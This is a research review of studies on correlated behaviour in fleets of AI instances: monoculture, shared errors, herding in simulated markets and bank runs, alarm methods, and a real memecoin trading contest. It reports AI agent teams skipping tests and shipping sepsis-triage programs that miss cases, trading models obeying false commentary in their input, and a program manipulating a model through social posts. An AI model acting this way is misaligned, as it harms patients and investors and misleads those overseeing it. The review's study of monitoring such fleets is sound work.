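Instances can agree without seeing what their peers have done. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a colour or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for matching another participant whose answer they couldn't see, and the rest would earn one for differing. The researchers calculated how often two answers matched.

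| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two instances would agree 58% of the time if each gave one answer 70% of the time and a second answer the other 30%, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Ballestero and colleagues call this baseline similarity "primary" monoculture and the adjustment to rewards "strategic" monoculture. The adjustment can be large on individual questions. When asked for a number, the models chose 1 in about 6% of answers without a reward and in 79% with a reward for matching.

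The overall increase from 58% to 72% may understate the effect of the reward. The prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, which the baseline prompt did not. When the researchers added that instruction to the baseline for the 14 models still available, agreement fell from 57% to 45%.

This kind of matching falls between herding and common response. Each instance considers what another is likely to choose, but has no decision to copy. The agreement would therefore persist in isolated replay if the operator deleted the peers' messages but kept an instruction to match them. To find the cause, the operator would have to vary the instruction too.

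The models were much worse at differing. Instances of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when the reward was for giving different answers. The models could produce alternatives. When the researchers asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two instances of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main test. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy lowered agreement by only about two percentage points.

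Naming a colour is an artificial task, and instances don't coordinate well on some other tasks. *Ex Machina*, a working paper on financial stability, had AI investors play a game in which they chose whether to withdraw money from a fund. The language models' beliefs differed enough to weaken their coordination, while simpler learning algorithms coordinated with one another and tended to withdraw too early.

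In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested what happens when instances have many chances to learn to differ. In each round of their game, 11 agents chose side A or side B at the same time. Everyone on the less popular side won a point, and everyone else lost one. Before each round, the agents could see which side had won the last three rounds. Some ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time), and the others on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

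When two, three or six of the agents ran on Pro, the average correlation between those agents' choices was between 0.22 and 0.25. It was 0.16 when all 11 ran on Pro. Among the Flash-Lite agents, the average correlation stayed close to zero.

The correlation lowered the agents' scores. When all the agents ran on Pro, the more capable model, each lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when they all ran on Flash-Lite. If 11 players tossed coins, each would lose about 0.25, so the Pro agents did worse than chance.

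Chong and colleagues call this herding, but the agents chose simultaneously and could not copy one another. They reacted in similar ways to the same record of winning sides. Suppose that after any given record, the model leans towards one side and each instance chooses that side with probability $q$. If the model leans towards A and B equally often, the correlation between two instances is

$$\rho = (2q-1)^2 .$$

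Chong and colleagues estimated $q$ at 0.737 from a single Pro agent playing against ten Flash-Lite agents. With that value, the formula gives a correlation of 0.22, which is very close to what they found in the mixed groups but higher than the 0.16 in the all-Pro group. An operator could similarly estimate how strongly a fleet will agree before deploying it by running one instance repeatedly on the same inputs.

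The researchers also gave each agent a private random number that it could use to break ties with its copies. The correlation among Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs of each setting, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Shared documents and shared training

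Instances may act alike because they look up the same documents. Song tested this in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, using agents that retrieved documents before trading cryptocurrency on past market data. The agents all had the same market data and could not communicate. As the proportion of documents they shared rose from 0% to 100%, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41.

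A very large group counts as about 25 independent members when the correlation is 0.04, but only 2.4 when it is 0.41. Song describes the change as herding, but no agent could observe another, so it is a common response. The experiment also suggests that an operator could monitor the overlap between the documents that instances retrieve, as well as their actions. Each instance retrieves its documents before it acts, so the overlap could rise before the instances' actions converge.

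*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) traced correlated errors to preference optimisation, a common training step in which a model learns from pairs of answers and becomes more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. This makes the model more helpful, but it can also concentrate its output on fewer answers.

The researchers set up prediction markets, in which participants bet on the answer to a question and the price reflects the bets. The participants were ten instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions. The errors of two instances had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten instances counted as only 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single instance working alone (70.2%). Using forty instances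 instead of five made no clear difference.

The instances could see the price before they bet, so some of the correlation might have come from following one another. But when instances of the same model answered alone, their errors already had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. This comparison, which works much like isolated replay, indicates that interaction added at most 0.11 to the correlation, and some of that difference may come from differences between the tests.

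To isolate the effect of training, Begin and colleagues used Tulu 3, a family of models with released versions from several stages of training. Preference optimisation raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one.

Correlation of this kind partly measures how consistent a model is, so a higher value doesn't have to mean a worse model. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. The correlation between its instances' errors is zero if the mistakes are random, and 1 if it always gets the same questions wrong. In the large Tulu model, preference optimisation made mistakes coincide more often but also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%.

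Adding randomness reduces the correlation but also reduces accuracy. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Raising it to 1.5 lowered the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. Giving the instances different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

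Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction-market operators should monitor the effective number of independent forecasters. That would be a reasonable measure of exposure, but measuring the correlation between errors requires the right answers, which operators of a real market learn only after the event. To get a warning beforehand, they would have to use test questions with known answers or rely on the correlation between actions.

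### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models' answers on questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, although nobody has publicly stated a direct relationship between the two models. Across hundreds of models, the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Chong and colleagues note that Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' actions.

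*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These studies compare different models, but errors are probably even more correlated between instances of one model. When Begin and colleagues tested four small models working alone, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for two different models.

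In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would fail together. They start from the finding, which they credit to Goel and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues, that models from different providers share wrong answers more often than their error rates would suggest. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how similar the texts were.

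Such a program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two responses share patterns, they take up less space when the program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. With $C(x)$ as the compressed length of response $x$ and $xy$ as the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}} .$$

The distance is close to zero for two identical texts, because the second copy adds almost nothing, and close to 1 for two unrelated texts. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of the characters in each response and measured the distances again, so that they could remove the part of the distance that came from the length of the responses or from how often each character appeared.

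The researchers then gave the models ten sets of unrelated test questions. On all ten, pairs with a greater compression distance chose the same wrong answers less often, after accounting for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses. The effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared failure after accounting for compression distance. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen using the distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other groups of similar accuracy.

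This comes closer to a warning than most of the other experiments, because an operator can use ordinary text to calculate the distance before any failure. But the distance predicts only which models will fail together, not when. Instances with different instructions might also produce measurably different text, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether those differences would predict shared failures within a fleet.

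### How agents can imitate little and still act alike

Hansen and Lee measured how an instance's decision depends on what others have done, while the other studies measured how similar the decisions are. Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with the high correlations in the other experiments because instances can make very similar decisions without imitating one another at all.

Traders' decisions can be correlated even when each trader follows a private signal and ignores the others. If the signals are separate and each is right 70% of the time, the formula from the minority game gives a correlation of (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 between two traders' decisions. If every trader gets the same signal, the correlation is 1.

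In the trading game, a computer drew a separate signal for each trader, and the instructions explained how to read it. An instance in a real fleet has to work out its signal from a news report or a customer's files. If thousands of instances misread the same report in the same way, they will all make the same mistake by relying on their own information.

### A team failure that agreement would not reveal

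Some groups of instances fail because they all leave out something important. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine instances of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, while a missed case is fatal.

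The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams gave up far more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two other models.

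In the teams, the manager split the work into eight parts and each programmer concentrated on one. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient records, to notice that it was missing cases, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were slower to help in an emergency when others were present. Across all the models, the estimated gap between single agents and teams was 24 percentage points. When the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of it.

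That percentage is not a clean measure of cause and effect, because the researchers did not control which teams ran the tests. They also relied on another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts. In a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, the link was clear only for Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents instead of the largest.

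The researchers' changes to the teams are stronger evidence. The most reliable change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of single agents. Having the instances review one another's work did not reliably help.

An index of agreement would probably miss this kind of failure. The programmers were writing different parts of the program, so there was no reason for their actions to become more alike as the danger grew. Even an LSV score based on whether each team had tested its program could fail, because if every team skipped the test, skipping it would become the baseline. An operator could instead count how often any instance tests the finished program and compare that with a single agent's rate on the same task.

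## Simulations of markets and herding alarms

Market history contains only a few crashes on which to test an alarm, but a simulation can produce hundreds of runs. The researcher also sets how strongly the simulated traders influence one another, and so can tell which alarms are false. Yang and colleagues used such a simulation to compare their own herding alarms, called GeomHerd, with older ones. Other researchers have filled simulated markets with language models to see when they fail together.

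### A test of herding alarms

Yang and colleagues simulated a market in which 66 traders repeatedly buy, sell or hold four assets. A trader's next action depends on a private signal, the average action of its neighbours and chance. The researchers tested five weights for the neighbours' actions and ran the market 80 times with each, for a total of 400 runs. At the three largest weights, the traders influence one another strongly enough to herd, so there were 240 herding runs and 160 others. The researchers counted a herd as formed once a measure of the traders' alignment passed 0.5.

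The alarms use a graph that links two traders if they took the same action in more than half of the last 100 steps. Traders who chose at random among three actions would match only a third of the time, so a link indicates unusual agreement. The next step is to calculate each link's curvature, a number that is high inside a close-knit group and negative where a link connects two separate groups.

To see how this works, imagine that each trader has a pile of sand, keeps half of it and divides the rest equally among the traders it has links to. For a link of length one, the curvature is

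$$\kappa = 1 - W,$$

where $W$ is the work needed to turn the pile of the trader at one end into the pile of the trader at the other, counting the amount of sand and how many links it has to cross.

Suppose eight traders form two groups of four. Each trader is linked to everyone else in their group, and a single link joins the two groups. Two traders in the same group who have no link outside it have nearly the same piles. Moving a third of the sand across one link turns one pile into the other, so the curvature of the link between them is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For the link that joins the groups, most of the sand has to cross from one group to the other, which takes 1.5 units of work, so the curvature is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

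As traders start to herd, their circles of like-minded traders should overlap more and the positive curvatures should rise. The herding alarm adds up how far the average positive curvature exceeds its starting level, and goes off when the total passes a threshold. A second alarm, for contagion, detects growth in the share of links with strongly negative curvature, along which behaviour might spread between groups.

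The table gives the results for these alarms and some of the older ones. A negative lead means the alarm typically went off after the herd had formed.

| Alarm | Herding runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSV measure | 100% | 100% | 355 |
| CSAD | 100% | 68% | 180 |
| CSAD combined with a network measure | 85% | 23% | −42 |
| Curvature of a graph of price correlations | 95% | 55% | 80 |
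| New herding alarm, strict setting | 4% | 7% | 178 |
| New herding alarm, sensitive setting | 52% | 76% | 272 |
| New contagion alarm | 65% | 81% | 318 |

The LSV alarm went off in every run, whether or not the traders herded, so its lead of 355 steps is not evidence that it can detect herding. A different threshold would probably not have helped, because when a herding run was paired with a non-herding run, the herding run had the higher LSV score only 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

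CSAD did better, detecting every herding run with a median lead of 180 steps, but it also gave false alarms in 68% of the runs without herding. About 69% of its alarms were correct, mainly because 60% of the test runs were herding runs. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct in a fleet that herded in only one period out of a hundred.

The paper's abstract reports the 272-step lead of the new herding alarm but not the 76% false-alarm rate that came with it. At that setting, herding was more common in runs where the alarm did not go off (75%) than in runs where it did (51%).

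The strict setting cut false alarms to 7%, but the alarm then caught only about 10 of the 240 herding runs. With so few cases, the lead of 178 steps is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 71 to 407). In all 25 combinations of settings tested, the alarm went off in a larger share of the other runs than of the herding runs.

Yang and colleagues argue that an alarm should be judged by its lead time in the runs where it goes off. But an alarm that always goes off early scores very well on this measure, as the LSV result shows. They also compared the lead times of pairs of alarms in runs where both went off. The strict herding alarm tended to come before the alarms based on graphs of prices, but each comparison used only six to nine runs, and only one difference was statistically significant. The new alarm went off about 43 steps later than CSAD, which could also be chance.

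All these results come from traders that follow fixed mathematical rules. The paper also describes a market in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays each trader with a different personality, but it reports no detection results for that market. The paper therefore gives no direct evidence of how well the alarms would work on language models.

The herding alarm's performance also depended on how many steps the researchers used to measure agreement. With 200 steps instead of 100, it caught 22% of herding runs instead of 4%, and with 50 steps it never went off. The researchers then tested it on a standard simulation of flocking, in which 600 particles adjust their direction to match their neighbours. Curvature at the moment a flock formed separated orderly from disorderly runs almost perfectly. But the alarm missed the flock in all 100 runs, because flocks formed within about 50 steps and the alarm needed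 100 to establish its baseline. An alarm tuned on slow traders could fail in the same way on a fleet whose instances answer one another within seconds.

A simpler statistic, the effective number of different kinds of action, may be more useful because it fell about 15 steps before the curvature rose. This number is 4 if the traders divide equally among four kinds of action and close to 1 if nearly all choose the same one. The researchers did not report how many herding runs it would catch as an alarm, or how many false alarms it would give.

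### Correlated trading with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues did use language models. Before simulating a market, they measured how similarly seven models from several companies act when they can't see one another. Each model traded in 64 scenarios with different prices, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys an asset that is too cheap, so the researchers first removed that part of each model's behaviour by fitting

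$$a = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(F - P) + r ,$$

where $a$ is the number of shares the model buys, $F$ is the asset's true value, $P$ is its price and $r$ is the residual, the part of the action that mispricing doesn't explain. Suppose a model usually buys one share for each dollar by which the asset is underpriced. If the asset is worth $120 and sells for $100, the model should buy 20 shares. If it buys 26, the residual is 6, perhaps because the price has been rising. Two models have correlated residuals if they tend to buy more than usual in the same scenarios.

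The seven models make 21 pairs, and the residuals were more strongly correlated in the more capable pairs. This was true whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers and vote. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, so an operator who buys models from several companies may get less diversity than expected. But the trend comes from seven models, and each appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent evidence.

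The researchers had each model respond to every scenario five times and averaged the responses. Averaging shows a model's typical behaviour more clearly, but it removes most of the variation between instances. Suppose each model's typical residual has variance 1 across scenarios, single responses scatter around it with variance 1, and two models' typical residuals have a correlation of 0.8. Single responses from the two models then have a correlation of 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.40. Averaging five responses cuts the variance of this scatter to 0.2, which raises the correlation to 0.8 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67.

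An index for a fleet would be calculated from single responses, so the lower figure is relevant. For two instances of one model, the correlation in this example would be 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Ross and colleagues could have estimated the real value from the five responses they collected, but they report only averages. The scatter may also explain part of the trend with capability. If more capable models are more consistent, their averages contain less noise and will correlate more strongly, even if their typical behaviour is no more alike.

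The trend could be true even though Hashemi and colleagues found in the song experiment that more capable models herded less. Across their 13 models, the rank correlation between capability and the effect of visible popularity was −0.85 when the list was ordered by popularity. That experiment measured how much models followed others, whereas the models in the 64 scenarios had nobody to follow. As models improve, the instances in a fleet may imitate one another less and still agree more. A herding index would then rise while the danger of a self-generated failure fell.

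Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for 100 rounds. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. The AI traders received an imprecise estimate of this value, while "noise traders" bought and sold at random. After each round the price changed according to

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{purchases} - \text{sales}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of traders and $\delta$ determines how strongly their orders move the price.

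Prices became more accurate as AI traders replaced noise traders. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that bought more shares for each dollar of underpricing corrected the price faster. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, traded the most cautiously and left the largest gap.

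*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model traders converged on the efficient price less well than human markets did. It used a double auction, in which the price emerges from buyers' and sellers' offers. The traders in the other simulation priced assets well, but they had a much easier task because the simulator gave them an estimate of the right price.

False commentary reversed the benefit. The more AI traders read that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the less accurate prices became, up to the five- to sevenfold gap mentioned earlier. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Each condition had only three runs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

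The comments also instructed the traders to use a lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether models obey instructions in their input. If all the traders valued a $100 asset 27.5% too low, they would push its price towards $72.50, and adding more of them would not correct it. False commentary could come from another trader. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the survey of trading agents, describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed public sentiment, and its profit rose by about 50%.

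A herding index would have given no warning in the market with false commentary. Under harmless commentary, every order moved the price in the right direction, so all the AI traders who placed an order in a given round were on the same side. One-sidedness was therefore already at its maximum when the market worked well, and it could not rise when the market failed. Comparing the orders with an independent estimate of the asset's value would have exposed the problem.

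### Bubbles and bank runs without an outside trigger

An index has a better chance when the trouble comes from the agents' reactions to one another. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, created such a market with six AI forecasters and no news. In each of 50 periods the forecasters predict the next period's price, and the simulator sets the current price at

$$p = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05},$$

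where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The asset is worth 60, because a forecast of 60 produces a price of exactly 60. But if everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price is 98.10. The forecasters are then off by only 1.90 and earn about 93% of the maximum reward, even though the price is far too high.

The forecasters could see the prices their predictions had produced, but not one another's predictions. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. When all six forecasters ran on the same model, four of the 15 models produced a bubble in every run, ten never did, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of its runs. For most of these models, an operator could have learned more from a few trial runs before deployment than from an alarm afterwards.

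The bubbles also grew quickly. In the original experiment, with human forecasters, bubbles took an average of 15.6 periods to peak. With OpenAI's o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B, they took about seven.

Saxena and colleagues split the forecasters' average squared error into the spread of the forecasts around their average and the squared error of that average. Suppose two forecasters predict 90 and 110 and the price is 130. Each forecast is 10 from their average, which contributes 10² = 100, and the average is 30 from the price, which contributes 30² = 900. A herding index can detect a shrinking spread but not the error that the forecasters share. Every instance of Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted exactly 60, so the forecasts had no spread, and the market was perfectly stable.

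Mixing models did not prevent bubbles. Six different models traded in one market, though only two of them had produced bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, and in 12% of the runs the first half was fairly calm and most of the turbulence came later. Models that were stable among their own copies behaved differently when they traded with other models. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it stopped predicting a price of 60 and began to anticipate the others' forecasts. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse.

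In a bank run, depositors can each have good reason to withdraw early, even though they all lose if everyone does. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running on the same model. Over 12 rounds, each depositor chose whether to withdraw after seeing the bank's finances and the total withdrawals from the previous round. The bank could repay everyone with interest if they all stayed, but it failed in 77% of 35 simulations across seven models. In a similar game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of simulations.

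The bank's finances show how withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, and owes each depositor 1.114 at the end for a deposit of 1. Once the cash is gone, it must sell 1.18 units of assets at a discount to pay out 1 unit. Those assets would eventually have been worth 1.33, but the withdrawal cancels a debt of only 1.114, so each such withdrawal costs the remaining depositors about 0.22. The bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 8.48 units.

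Some of these withdrawals are not herding. Nobody has withdrawn when the first round begins, so the first withdrawals must come from the model's own caution. Later ones may be reactions to the reported total, and Fu and colleagues encouraged such reactions by warning in the instructions that heavy withdrawals might indicate risk. They did not calculate a herding index or run a version that hid the withdrawals, which would have separated the two causes.

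The depositors' stated probabilities of withdrawing could still serve as a warning. Each depositor gave a probability, and the simulator then drew the action at random. In the basic game the average stated probability rose towards 53%. An operator who collected such probabilities from a fleet would see caution growing before all of it turned into withdrawals, though nobody has tested how reliable this would be.

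In 26 of the 29 runs in which the borrower defaulted, it did so before its first assets paid out in round 4, which left little time to act. Preventing failures depended on getting agents to commit early. When depositors could form a coalition whose members gave up the right to withdraw without notice, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Across the experiment, runs in which more than 45% of agents committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% for runs in which no more than 10% did.

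The failure rates are weak evidence about real banks, because the researchers chose finances that made a bank run possible but avoidable. The bank still failed in 17 of 20 simulations when they gave it more cash and better returns, so the result does not depend on one particular setting. A model's record in one game also did not predict its record in another. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived all five simulations, but the borrower defaulted in all five simulations of the lending game.

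Ruaño and Rajan (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, added social links between AI depositors in a simulation based on the American bank failures of 2023. Withdrawals spread from Silicon Valley Bank to First Republic, which lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while other regional banks lost only 6%. Because the simulator supplied the links, the result shows that AI depositors can spread a panic, but not how often real ones would have the opportunity.

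### Similarity inside the models

Agents might disagree in ordinary conditions and still fail together because they interpret the world in the same way. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) proposes a way to test this. Each trading agent in its model turns market data into features, then weighs those features to forecast the next return. Suppose two agents both look at price trends and ignore debt. If one bets that trends continue and the other bets that they reverse, they will usually disagree, but neither will see a debt crisis coming.

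A proposed experiment would compare two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by about the same amount on average. One group would use similar features and the other would use different ones. Both groups would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If similar features are dangerous in themselves, the first group should become more synchronised under stress.

The paper contains the equations, the experimental plan and the hypotheses, but no simulation results. Its conclusion discusses "the existence of a positive critical representation threshold", a level of similarity beyond which markets become fragile, as if it were a result, but so far it is only a prediction.

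Even if the prediction proved correct, the measure would not work as an alarm for a fleet running on one model. It compares how two agents represent the same data, and two instances with identical weights represent identical inputs in the same way, apart from small computational differences, so the distance between them would always be close to zero. The measure could help an operator choose between different models, but it would not detect changes in a fleet's risk, which would have to come from the instances' inputs and interactions.

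### Lead time and the simulator's rules

The simulated bank takes at least three rounds to fail because a rule limits it to processing 3.75 units of withdrawals per round, and it becomes insolvent after 8.48. If it had to pay everyone at once, it could fail in the first round, before any depositor had seen what the others did.

The pricing rule can determine whether agreement helps. In the market of Ross and colleagues, suppose every trader buys $\lambda$ shares for each dollar of underpricing. Each round multiplies the gap between value and price by $1 - \delta\lambda$. If $\delta\lambda$ is 0.2, a gap of $20 shrinks to $16 and then $12.80. If it is 2.5, the same gap leads the price to overshoot the true value by $30 and then fall $45 below it, even though the traders are just as well informed and agree just as much. A simulation with a less liquid market could make the same behaviour look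 dangerous.

The timing of herding in the GeomHerd test may be artificial too. Yang and colleagues list one setting for the strength of influence during a base period and another for afterwards, so the herds seem to form after a change that the researchers scheduled. In a fleet, influence might grow slowly over weeks or jump when someone connects two groups of instances. *The Physics of Price Discovery* found jumps in influence in records of small investors' trades.

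A lead measured in steps also has no fixed length in real time. CSAD's 180-step lead would last 15 minutes if the agents acted every five seconds and about six months if they acted once a day. Researchers can use simulations to compare alarms on the same runs and count their false alarms. The LSV alarm's failure is therefore informative, since it had a complete record of every trade and still did not distinguish a herd from ordinary trading. The 180-step lead is much weaker evidence about a real fleet, whose operator would have to measure the lead again with the fleet's own model, tasks and connections.

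## Records of deployed agents

DX Terminal Pro was a trading contest in which thousands of instances of one AI model traded against each other with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked, and a later paper by the same group, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gives more of the results. The group belongs to DXRG, the company that ran the contest.

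Owners put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, and a separate instance of the same Qwen3 model ran each one. About every five minutes, an instance received the latest market data and chose whether to buy one of 12 tokens, sell one or do nothing. The tokens were memecoins, which have no business or income behind them. Owners could set five sliders, such as one for risk, and write a strategy in plain language, but they couldn't choose individual trades. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, and only about 4% of the 7.5 million decisions led to a trade.

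The instances often traded the same token at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. Over the whole contest, the researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts' portfolios also rose from 0.304 to 0.473. The researchers don't say what any of these figures would be by chance, so it isn't obvious which are surprising.

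### What chance and the rules would produce

About 300,000 trades in 21 days is roughly 100 every ten minutes. If the trades were spread evenly over 12 tokens, with as many sales as purchases, accounts would sell each token about four times in ten minutes. If they sold independently at that rate, a token would be sold at least ten times in about 1% of ten-minute periods. The contest had about 36,000 such periods, counting each token separately, so chance would produce about 360 cascades, less than a tenth of the number the researchers counted.

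But the number of tokens later fell below 12. DXRG (2026) announced that, from day 7, it would eliminate the token with the lowest market value at set intervals until only one remained. The same amount of trading would then be spread over fewer tokens. With six tokens left, chance alone would produce ten sales of a given token in about 32% of ten-minute periods, and with three left, in about 97%. If the eliminations were evenly spaced between days 7 and 19 and the fleet stayed equally active, chance would produce about 3,100 cascades, most of the total.

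This estimate is rough, because trading was surely busier at some times than others. The researchers also seem to have counted a long run of selling as a single cascade. The largest had 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds, so it must have lasted more than half an hour. This way of counting would lower the number expected by chance late in the contest, when ordinary selling would rarely have dropped below the threshold. Someone with the trading records could get a proper baseline by moving each sale to a random time on the same day and counting the cascades again. The POOPCOIN cascade is hard to explain by chance, because one sale every 9.5 seconds is 63 in ten minutes, more than the fleet's average for all tokens combined.

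The rise in portfolio overlap has a similar problem, because eliminating tokens from the contest could produce a rise as large as the real one without any imitation. The overlap measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of tokens that both accounts hold by the number that at least one of them holds. If one account holds tokens A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If every account held four tokens picked at random, the average overlap would be 0.22 with 12 tokens in the contest, 0.36 with eight and 0.52 with six.

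The rules also increased overlap because anyone who held an eliminated token received some of the leading token as compensation. Many accounts therefore came to hold the same token without deciding to buy it.

Barton and colleagues also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods in which agents both bought and sold the same token, and they conclude that one model can produce varied behaviour. The figure is weak evidence against herding, because a period qualifies even if it has 400 purchases and only one sale. If accounts bought and sold independently, about 87% of trades would fall in such periods with 12 tokens, and a higher share with fewer tokens. Ordinary trading would therefore be expected to produce a figure like this, and a few large rushes would hardly change it.

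### Whether the instances followed one another

Neither chance nor eliminations can explain the rush into FEET, which came before the first elimination was due. The whole fleet averaged about 600 trades an hour across all tokens, but at the peak, accounts bought FEET at a rate of 441 a minute. Even if every active account made 15 decisions an hour, the highest rate Barton and colleagues give, at least half of the fleet's decisions in that minute were to buy FEET.

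The instances could not message each other, but they all saw the same recent prices, trading volumes and trader counts for each token. Each purchase of FEET raised the figures that the next instances saw. Barton and colleagues think this helped the rush grow, and that the shared model and instructions probably added to it, but they don't claim to have isolated a cause.

This behavior can reasonably be called herding. Only the agents could trade in these markets, and memecoins have no earnings to report, so nearly all the market data reflected what the agents had just done. An instance that bought FEET because its price and volume were rising was following its peers, even if its instructions didn't mention them.

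The owners are another possible cause. In a second announcement, DXRG (2026) described human strategy as the only thing that varied between accounts. Owners could talk to each other, and an instruction such as "buy now", marked as high priority, overrode an account's sliders. If hundreds of owners gave that instruction for FEET, the herding occurred among the owners, and the instances were following their instructions. The company stored every strategy text, so it could check this, but neither paper reports that it did.

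The timing of the purchases could also help show whether the instances were reacting to one event or to each other's purchases. Each instance ran about every five minutes, so if they had all reacted to one event, nearly all the purchases would have come within about five minutes of it. If earlier purchases had prompted later ones, the rush would have taken several rounds to build up. The papers give only the total for the hour and the peak rate. At that rate, 1,544 purchases would take three and a half minutes, so the figures fit a single burst as well as a gradual build-up.

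The instances may also have shared a preference for certain tokens. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test in which the company swapped token names in real trading situations, using 383 names and 18,560 calls to several models. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. Such a preference could lead a whole fleet to buy the same token without any contact between instances. The same method could test for herding. If the company kept the names but gave FEET the market figures of a less actively traded token, any drop in purchases would show how much the instances had relied on the crowd's activity.

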